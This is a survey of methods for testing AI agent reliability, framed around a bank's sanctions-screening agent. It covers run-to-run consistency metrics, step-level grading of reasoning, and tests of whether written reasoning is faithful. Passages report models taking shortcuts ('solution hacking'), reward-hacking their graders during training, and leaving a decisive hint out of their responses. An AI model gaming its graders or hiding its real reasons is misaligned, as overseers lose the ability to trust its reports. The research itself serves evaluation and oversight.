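One good run on Larkfield doesn't show that the next will go the same way, however the bank customises its model. To check, testers run the same case several times with nothing changed, then again with the request reworded or the tools' data in a new format. They compare the answers and the action records.

### Scoring answers and steps

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a set of measures around this design. The simplest is outcome consistency. If $s_t$ is the share of runs on task $t$ that succeeded and $f_t$ the share that failed, then over $T$ tasks

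$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(s_t-f_t)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Two further measures, which they call trajectory consistency, compare the action records of every pair of runs. One looks at the mix of actions. It turns each of the $K$ runs on a task into a distribution $p$ over types of action, such as 25% register queries, and computes

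$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}}=1-\frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_t^{(i)},p_t^{(j)}\big).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two distributions lie from their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no action in common. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms for the same comparison.

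The other looks at order:

$$C^{s}_{\text{traj}}=1-\frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_{\text{lev}}\big(a_t^{(i)},a_t^{(j)}\big)}{\max\big(|a_t^{(i)}|,|a_t^{(j)}|\big)}.$$

Here $a$ is a run's sequence of actions and $d_{\text{lev}}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other.

Suppose five runs on Larkfield all end in a correct approval. Four carry out the ownership query, register query, sanctions search and verdict in that order, and the fifth swaps the register query and the sanctions search. Outcome consistency is 1, and so is action-mix consistency, because every run contains the same four actions. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, which divided by four steps gives a distance of 0.5. The fifth run appears in four of the ten pairs, so the average distance is $4\times0.5/10=0.2$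 and order consistency is 0.8.

The bank's procedure allows either order, so this lower score doesn't point to a fault. The scores change if the fifth run leaves out the sanctions search instead:

| Fifth run | Outcome | Action mix | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-B-D (harmless swap) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A-B-D (no sanctions search) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.9 |

Leaving out a step counts as one edit and swapping two adjacent steps counts as two, so the run that broke the procedure by leaving out a step lowers the order score less than the run that swapped two steps.

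An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency. If the model approved Pellgate, whose part-owner is on a sanctions list, in all five runs, its score would be perfect. A different measure, pass^k, gives no credit for repeated failure. It is the chance that $k$ runs of a task all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

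which testers then average over tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds.

*AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Its pass@8 is 100%, but its pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials avoids both failures. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too pessimistic if the agent's true success rate is 80%, since eight independent runs would then all succeed 17% of the time. The pass^8 formula is right on average over many tasks, but ten trials of a single task give a very rough estimate.

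### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times.

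For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One question asked about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one version of it ended "latest census pls". For the format test, the researchers changed the tools' field names and data formats, so a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. They also made tools fail at random.

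Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved much less. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness to the changes above, and how well the models predicted their own success. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low throughout, so agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

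The models repeated their choice of actions much more consistently than the order of those actions, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". The formulas guarantee that the order score is never the higher of the two, because any difference in the mix of actions is also a difference between the sequences and lowers the order score by at least as much. The informative result is therefore how large the gap was.

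Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The study's design may also contribute. A weak model that fails a task in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, while a better model that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04. The researchers also set the temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) to zero where they could, but the reasoning models didn't allow this and ran at their default settings.

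Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well. They differed much more when tasks were reworded. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a customer-service request allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls however it is worded, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to a different web search. The bank's task is more like τ-bench because it has three search tools and a fixed procedure.

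Their score for rewording is the accuracy on reworded requests divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model could therefore fail 20 tasks that it had solved before, solve 20 that it had failed, and still score 1. The score also doesn't use the action records. The bank should instead compare the verdict and steps for each application with those for its reworded version. It also needs to rerun the original applications unchanged, since some verdicts would have changed without any rewording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar design, which compares reworded prompts with reruns in which everything is frozen.

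### Equal averages, unequal reliability

Two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can learn to send to a person, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Reliability therefore needs to be measured separately even for highly capable models, though Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary for a model that never fails.

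*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this among recent models. Each model had 20 attempts at each of 507 business workflows, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to a bank's internal software. The grader checked the final state of the records, so it accepted any valid sequence of steps but rejected wrong or extra changes.

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
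|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point in average success, but the number of tasks solved in every run was more than twice as high for GPT-6 Astra. A bank could find out which kinds of application GPT-6 Astra handles reliably and give the rest to staff, which would be much harder with Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration that allowed retries would have made it look excellent.

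Averages hide this kind of instability because gains and losses cancel out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a case in which 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 passed every time. When the researchers reran 50 tasks that already had a recorded score, 18% to 46% gave varying results, depending on the model, but the average score over all tasks hardly moved.

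Recent models can also be very steady. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The model fully succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks and in none on the other six. Its outcome consistency is 0.97 by Rabanser and colleagues' formula, which counts the six tasks it never completed as just as consistent as tasks it always completed.

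### The same tools with different inputs

Both trajectory measures compare types of action but not the inputs the model gave each tool. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured inputs as well. Six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same input. The sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, on the same kind of scale as the order measure above, while the inputs had an average overlap of 0.69. The overlap was 0.52 for vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for well-specified tasks.

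Runs were correct 90% of the time when tool sequences were very similar and 61% of the time when they weren't. This difference is partly a result of the grading, which marked a run wrong if it left out a required tool. Variation in inputs had no clear relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that it is harmless. That conclusion wouldn't apply to the bank. Yagubyan's example is a search for "alice" instead of "Alice" in a directory that ignores capitals, but a sanctions search for "Susan Clark" instead of "Susan Clarke" could miss the match.

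Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those steps. But the tasks took about two or three calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge. At the bank, the sanctions search comes after the ownership query, so a monitor that covers only the first two steps could easily miss that the search was skipped.

Exact comparison also has the opposite fault of counting two ways of writing the same date as a difference. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes comparing the meaning of the actions at each turn. That would remove many false alarms, but a bank would have to make sure the comparison didn't treat "Clark" and "Clarke" as the same name.

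### Where the variation comes from

If runs differ, the obvious remedy is to remove the randomness. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tests randomness and two other explanations for the differences on OSWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

They first made three smaller open-weight models always pick the most likely token. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by about five percentage points for UI-TARS-1.5 and OpenCUA, but fell from 22% to 17% for a Qwen model. None of the models became fully reliable, because the desktop can vary between runs. A model with no randomness can also repeat the same mistake in every run, when sampling again might have avoided it.

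With three stronger models, they tried cosmetic changes to the desktop, clearer instructions, and plans based on earlier runs. The figures below are again the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
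| Clarified instructions and a revised plan | 65% | 66% | 42% |

Clarifying the instructions improved GPT-5's results by 12 points and Claude's by six. The researchers based the clarifications on the grading scripts, so they told the models more precisely what the grader would check. This makes a benchmark easier, but a bank sets its own standard and should spell it out. Much of a model's apparent unreliability may come from requests that have several reasonable readings when the grader accepts only one.

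For the last row, the researchers examined earlier runs of the same task, wrote a plan from what had worked and failed, and revised it after another round. GPT-5 gained a further seven points. Claude lost four points with the first plan and recovered most of them with the revision. The method also required knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, so the bank could use it only on applications whose correct verdict it already knew.

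### From one applicant to the next

All these studies repeat a single task. Reasoning consistency also requires the model to use the same procedure on comparable cases, and ten identical runs on Larkfield are weak evidence of how the model treats the next joinery.

Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate the two. They took 9,191 recorded attempts by six agent systems to fix software bugs and described each attempt by 12 features, such as its length, its error rate and the share of steps spent editing files. They trained a classifier to predict success from these features. For each attempt, they then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, which gave a list of 12 numbers. They defined a system's consistency as the average similarity between its lists, where 1 means that the lists all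 point in the same direction.

| System | Across different tasks | Repeated attempts at one task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Llama 405B's attempts at the same bug were moderately similar, but its attempts at different bugs had almost no pattern in common. The two smaller Llama models showed the same split. Success rates don't reveal these differences in consistency. Llama 405B fixed 26% of its bugs and GPT-4o 25%, but GPT-4o scored 0.81 for consistency across tasks, although on only 116 attempts.

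The exact numbers deserve little weight. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the classifier, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54 and the divide between Claude and Llama disappeared. The Llama systems all ran inside the same surrounding software, which may account for some of their behaviour. The features also describe only what an attempt looks like from the outside, so they can't show whether the agent had the right idea about the bug.

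The bank could use this distinction by running the model several times on each of a set of similar companies and comparing the logs both within and between companies. It would have to choose the companies carefully, because an applicant with six layers of ownership should have a longer log than Larkfield, and a low score across such different cases wouldn't be a concern.

### What a repeated path is worth

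None of these measures shows why the model made a decision. Two runs with identical action records may have approved Larkfield for different reasons, and repeating Larkfield more times won't distinguish those reasons. Repeating Pellgate as well would, because only a model that uses the search result should approve one and decline the other every time.

A model may also take the same wrong path every time. If it skips the sanctions search in all five runs on Larkfield, it scores 1 on outcome, action mix and order. The path consistency that Schabert and Peters measured has a similar limit, because the most common sequence may be wrong. Testers can also miss a model that skips the search only occasionally. If it does so in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that all five runs will include the search.

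Variation in the steps a model takes, however, may be legitimate. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. It succeeded in all five runs, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run it entered formulas row by row, and in the shortest it selected the whole column and filled it with a single formula. Consistency would not be a good reason to prefer the longer method.

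Rabanser and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that an agent that explores different routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and that variety is desirable in a brainstorming tool. But they argue that the value of a consistent path depends on the need for auditing. Varying sequences make a process harder to review or reproduce, and where nobody needs to do either, users can leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses their measures to vet agents but keeps them separate, and testers set a minimum result for each before the runs begin.

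The bank's auditors care more about specific steps than about resemblance between runs. If they checked each log against the procedure, they would accept the run with the harmless swap and reject the one without a search, even though the order score ranked the one without a search higher. The consistency scores are more useful for deciding which logs to read. If nine logs for one company agree and the tenth doesn't, a reviewer should read the tenth, and then one of the nine in case they all share a mistake.

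## Studies that grade written reasoning step by step

When the model approves a company despite a near match between names, such as Susan Clark and the listed Susan Clarke, the log records the search and its result but not why the model treated them as different people. Any reason the model gave is in its written reasoning, and someone has to judge whether that reason is sound. Researchers have developed ways to grade such text step by step. The grades apply only to what the model wrote, not to the computation behind its answer.

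### Splitting a trace and marking the steps

Most researchers start a new step wherever the trace has a blank line. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, note that this can cut a piece of code or algebra in two, and that it works badly for a model that rarely leaves blank lines. They count a blank line as a boundary only if it follows the end of a sentence. A language model could mark the boundaries instead, but it may place them differently each time or alter the text. The division affects the score, since a trace with one bad step is 95% correct if divided into 20 steps and 80% correct if divided into five.

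A grader can mark each step for factual support (whether it agrees with the evidence), logical validity (whether it follows from what came before), relevance (whether the decision needs it) and conformity (whether it does what the procedure requires at that point). Some fields need a looser standard of validity. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires each step of a diagnosis to be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, but not to follow strictly from it. Deciding whether "Clark" and "Clarke" are the same person calls for the same kind of judgement.

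These marks can diverge, as two invented traces show. The first is for Pellgate Joinery, the applicant with a listed owner:

1. The register shows that Pellgate is active.
2. Susan Clarke and David Marsh own half each.
3. The sanctions search finds an exact match for Clarke.
4. One match is enough to decline, so I decline without searching for Marsh.

The second is for Larkfield Joinery, whose owners are on no list:

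1. The register shows that Larkfield is active.
2. Two people own half each.
3. Searches for both find no match.
4. So neither of them has ever traded with a sanctioned company.
5. I approve.

Both verdicts are right. The trouble is in step 4 each time:

| Step 4 | Supported | Valid | Relevant | Conforms to the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellgate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the bank requires a search for every owner |
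| Larkfield | No | No | No | Yes, all the checks ran in order |

A grader that marks only validity would pass the Pellgate trace and fail the Larkfield one, while a grader that marks only conformity would do the reverse. Step-by-step marking can also miss omissions. If the Pellgate trace had not mentioned Marsh again, there would have been no bad step to mark. To catch an omission, the grader needs a list of what the trace should contain.

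### Choosing a grader

One way to get such a list is to have an expert write a reference solution. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes this approach in MedCaseReasoning, a test of 897 published medical cases. One judge model compares the tested model's diagnosis with the correct one. Another checks whether the tested model's reasoning covers each step that a clinician wrote. This catches omissions, but adding a false step doesn't lower the coverage score.

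A trained step grader, or process reward model, learns from labelled examples to give each step a numerical score. It takes little compute to run and can supply the rewards for process supervision. However, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that such graders measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. For example, the Pellgate step that skips Marsh leads to the correct answer every time.

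A general language model can also act as the judge. It writes out its objections, and the bank can give it the procedure to grade against. Human experts remain the standard for assessing every other kind of judge, but they are slow. In Pandit and colleagues' study, annotators and reviewers spent more than 500 hours on 1,860 steps of olympiad mathematics, or about 16 minutes a step.

Formal checkers are programs that test a step or an action against exact rules. They give the same verdict every time, but somebody has to write the rules correctly. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether language models can write such programs. In one task, a valid action had to change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol's checker failed to read the profile and rejected all six valid cases. Claude Opus 4.8's checker accepted all six, but it also accepted 12 of 18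 invalid cases because it didn't properly check the name and email. Kimi K3's checker accepted two of the invalid cases.

*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's next-token probabilities shift from one step to the next, and uses the shifts to predict whether the answer is right without an outside grader. With small open-weight models, this separated right from wrong answers well in mathematics but hardly at all in medicine. The method also requires probabilities that a hosted service may not release, and the bank couldn't use it to find which step was at fault.

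### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, the best-known test of step graders, contains model-written solutions to mathematics problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or labelled the whole solution correct, and the grader has to do the same. If $a$ is the grader's accuracy on solutions with an error and $b$ its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is

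$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A grader that approves everything gets every sound solution right and every faulty one wrong, so it scores zero.

ProcessBench is now too easy as a test of whether models can detect that a solution contains an error. *OPV* (2025) reports that most reasoning models score above 90% on this task, although many open models still struggle to locate the error. The solutions came from older models that did not reason at length and made elementary mistakes.

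Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify as a harder successor. It contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a grader can't rely on knowing the final answer. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. By this standard, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only four of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

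The study tested 29 graders on several tasks, including finding the first error, as in ProcessBench, and marking every step. Both columns use the same kind of balanced score, out of 100.

| Grader | First error | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 |

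The last row shows a trained step grader that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Weak graders all failed by passing nearly everything. The published averages imply that the Qwen grader accepted about 90% of correct steps but caught only about 22% of wrong ones. Even Claude Sonnet 4 caught fewer than half of the wrong steps.

Newer models have not raised the top score. When Wang and colleagues repeated the every-step test with the original prompt in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, slightly below GPT-5. With their own prompt, which also asks for evidence and a severity rating, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The steps Opus marked as wrong usually were wrong, but it missed 37% of the wrong steps.

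Several weaker judges together can make up much of the difference. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b mark each solution separately and then debate their findings. This jury scored 82.3, against 69.3 for the best single copy, and cost about a sixth as much as one pass with Opus. A simple majority vote did much worse, because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same step. Simply pooling all the flagged steps gave most of the benefit. On DeltaBench, which covers science, coding and general reasoning as well as mathematics, the jury scored only 61.5 and Opus 58.4, so the bank shouldn't assume that a good score in mathematics carries over to its own work.

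Looking for the first error may also be wrong for the bank, because an auditor wants every breach, including a missed sanctions search that comes after a harmless slip in arithmetic. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) stresses that an error can become visible later than the step where it was made. For example, if the model misreads the ownership record and then searches for the wrong person, the false statement "no match for the owner" comes a step after the real mistake. *GPRM* (2026) describes a test closer to the bank's needs, Agent Error Bench, in which graders must find the earliest critical error in the record of an agent's run and identify the part of the agent responsible.

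Judges do far better with a list of specific things to check. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a grading system checked agents' runs against 411 process criteria and 2,175 outcome criteria. On the process criteria, it scored 0.97 out of 1 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.96 with Claude Fable 5.1. The task and measure differ from Hard2Verify's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a bank with a written procedure can ask "did the model search for both owners?", which is easier to answer than "is anything wrong here?"

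### Scoring the answer and the steps separately

To measure how often models reach right answers through wrong steps, researchers need problems whose correct steps they already know. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates such problems by computer. It creates a small fictional world of people, attributes and if-then rules, some of which involve arithmetic. It works backwards from a question to build a chain of facts and rules that leads to the answer, then adds irrelevant facts as distractions. Because the world is fictional, a model can't answer from memory.

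The model solves the problem and then writes a summary that names the rule and facts behind each step. Software extracts the steps and checks whether each step's facts satisfy its rule's conditions and whether its conclusion is right. A fully correct chain of steps gets full marks, even if it differs from the reference chain. Otherwise, the process score is the share of the reference chain's conclusions that the model correctly derived.

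In one case, a model should have calculated an intermediate value of 25,913 but wrote 26,047. The last rule took the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(88\times 26{,}047-96,\ -69)=-69.$$

The correct value would also have given −69, so the answer was right. The process score was 0.6 because the miscalculated step and the step that relied on it earned no marks, leaving three good steps out of five.

Liu and colleagues tested 29 models. These are results from the hardest of their four main problem sets:

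| Model | Answer score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 5% |

On an extra set with longer chains, GPT-5 mini's scores fell to 55% for answers and 23% for process. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

Both columns are averages over all the problems, so the gap between them isn't the share of right answers with bad reasoning. The method grades a summary the model wrote afterwards, not the original working, so a model that reasons soundly still loses process marks if it leaves a fact out of the summary. That may explain much of Qwen3-32B's gap. A bank that asked its model for a list of checks at the end would have the same problem.

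### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models engage in "solution hacking", reaching the correct answer by a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning the problem was meant to test. For example, a model might guess a formula and check that it fits the given numbers without ruling out the alternatives. The study collected 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three language models judged each solution without seeing the reference answer.

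| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The panel flagged 2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28% at competition level and 37% on the hardest set. A bank that tests its model on simple companies may therefore see almost no guesswork, then find a lot of it on companies with complex ownership. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than Opus 4.7.

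Ren and colleagues also told three of the stronger models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the instructions also discouraged the models from answering some problems they could have solved properly.

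Wang and colleagues' jury gives a second estimate, for competition mathematics. Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model, made 1,920 attempts at the problems in a 2026 contest and answered 1,536 correctly. The jury found at least one real defect in the reasoning behind 505 (33%) of the correct answers and 97% of the wrong ones. The traces were long, averaging 13,000 tokens, so many of the defects may not have affected the result. Defects that the jury rated fatal averaged 0.17 per correct answer and 2.31 per wrong one. Nobody checked the jury's objections on these traces against human marking.

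In medicine, the evidence is mainly about whether models apply guidelines. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions that physicians wrote in Chinese. Every model scored at least 97% when asked to recall what a guideline recommends. Scores fell to between 29% and 66% of the available marks when the question described a patient and supplied the relevant facts, and to between 18% and 45% when it gave a complete laboratory report without stating a problem.

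For the laboratory reports, Zhao and colleagues split the reasoning into stages and marked each against the physicians' criteria. The models averaged 77% for picking out the relevant findings, 39% for calculations, 17% for matching the findings to evidence, 37% for applying the evidence to the patient and 16% for recommending what to do next. A model could interpret the case correctly and still lose marks for matching findings to evidence, because those marks required naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, and the prompt hadn't asked for one.

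*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found a similar gap in conversations with several turns. Eight models detected the relevant guideline recommendations 71% to 90% of the time but adhered to them only 22% to 63% of the time. For the bank, a model's ability to recite the sanctions rule is therefore poor evidence that it will apply the rule to a particular owner.

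Neither medical study reports the share of correct diagnoses that rested on faulty reasoning. The evidence from law is even thinner and covers only one step of an argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can check that a cited source supports the point at issue. On hard cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 83% of the cases it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54% and wrongly flagged 5%. A legal test may have several elements that the facts must all satisfy, and an argument can cite the right authority for every element but still misapply one of them.

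### Sound routes that the reference lacks

A grader that compares every reasoning trace with a single reference solution will mark down good reasoning that uses a different approach. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a response based on equivalent international guidance may have lost marks because their criteria came mostly from Chinese sources.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by accepting any correct chain. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 got full marks for a valid two-step solution, although the reference solution had five steps. That policy is right for a logic puzzle, but at the bank it would give full marks to the Pellgate trace that skips the search for Marsh, because a match for Clarke alone justifies declining the company. The bank may want the second search anyway, perhaps because it has to report every match it can find.

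Ren and colleagues take a middle course and judge a method by whether experts would accept it for that particular problem. They allow a solver to try out possible solutions if it covers them all, but not if it stops at the first that seems to fit. This distinction is hard to apply, and one of their own examples is doubtful. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended derivation with a search. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. The solution is valid even though it breaks their protocol, and their percentages may include other solutions like it.

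The bank doesn't have to choose between strict and lenient grading if it grades the mandatory steps separately from the rest of the reasoning. It can check the mandatory steps against the procedure and the log, giving no credit for clever workarounds, and grade the rest on whether it is supported and valid, without a reference solution. A model that declines Pellgate after one search would then get a good grade for its logic, but the bank would also record a breach of procedure.

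### How far to trust the graders

Ren and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with those of scientists on 300 solutions and found that they agreed 75% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the scientists found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Only one scientist labelled each solution, so it is unknown how often two scientists would have agreed.

Because misses outnumbered false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds. That doesn't follow for every model. If the true share of shortcuts is $p$ and those error rates hold, the panel will flag

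$$0.61p+0.17(1-p)$$

of the solutions. This is less than $p$ only when $p$ is above about 30%. If the true share were 10%, the panel would flag 21%. The real false-alarm rate must vary, since the panel flagged only 2% of solutions to easy problems, but the figures could be wrong in either direction. Comparisons between models need some caution too. No model judged its own solutions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 faced only two judges, who both had to agree before a solution counted as a shortcut. For other models, two out of three was enough. That makes Gemini's 8.2% look better than it otherwise might.

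Human graders also disagree, most of all on questions of judgement. Zhao and colleagues compared their automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 individual criteria. Its agreement with the physicians' majority was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while each physician's agreement with the others averaged 0.90. But on whether a response had correctly applied evidence to the patient, the physicians' agreement, after allowing for chance, was only 0.48 to 0.69. Nobody can show that an automated grader is right where the experts disagree on the answer. Before the bank buys a grader for near matches, it should have several compliance officers mark the same cases and measure how often they agree.

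Graders may also reward length. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed responses to the same cases, and scores rose by about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of this increase is fair, because a longer response may contain more of what the criteria require. Correcting for length left the ranking on the laboratory cases unchanged. Fluent text can also mislead graders. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that later steps often stay consistent with an early mistake and reinforce it, so each step fits the ones around it although the whole is wrong. If the model has misidentified an owner, a judge that sees only two or three steps at a time could easily approve everything that follows.

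The risks grow if the bank also uses the grader in training, because the model then learns to produce whatever the grader marks highly. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) mention such reward hacking as a known danger of using a language model to verify answers during training, and Cai and colleagues warn that systems can exploit or overfit to their validators. A grader that misses four shortcuts in ten would keep rewarding the kinds it misses. If it also gives longer traces higher marks, the model may learn to pad its case notes. The bank should therefore keep a second grader out of training and have compliance officers mark a fresh sample of traces after each round. If the training grader's marks rise and the officers' don't, the model has learned to raise its marks without reasoning better.

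## Tests of whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer

A grader can approve every line of a trace without learning whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. Suppose a company's owner, Susan Clark, has nearly the same name as a listed person, Susan Clarke. The model approves the company and writes that the two women's birth dates differ. That is true and a good reason, but the model may have approved the company because of its prestigious address, and might have done the same if the dates had been identical.

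Researchers use three kinds of test to look for gaps between a model's written reasoning and the computation behind its answer. In the first, they plant a hint that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the second, they edit or cut the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the third, they read and alter the activations inside the network. Hint tests need only the model's text, edit tests need a model that will continue from altered reasoning, and activation tests need the weights. A bank that uses a hosted model can therefore run little besides hint tests, and only on summaries of the reasoning.

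### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models picked (A) more often, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended such hint tests to reasoning models. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), they found that models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

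Young studied 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final response separately for words connected with the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and response | 32.4% |
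| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the responses would have missed the hint in two-thirds of these cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its response in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in a response.

The word search can produce false matches because its list includes "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a model might use for other reasons. False matches are more likely in reasoning thousands of tokens long than in a short response. The search can also miss paraphrases, as Young acknowledges.

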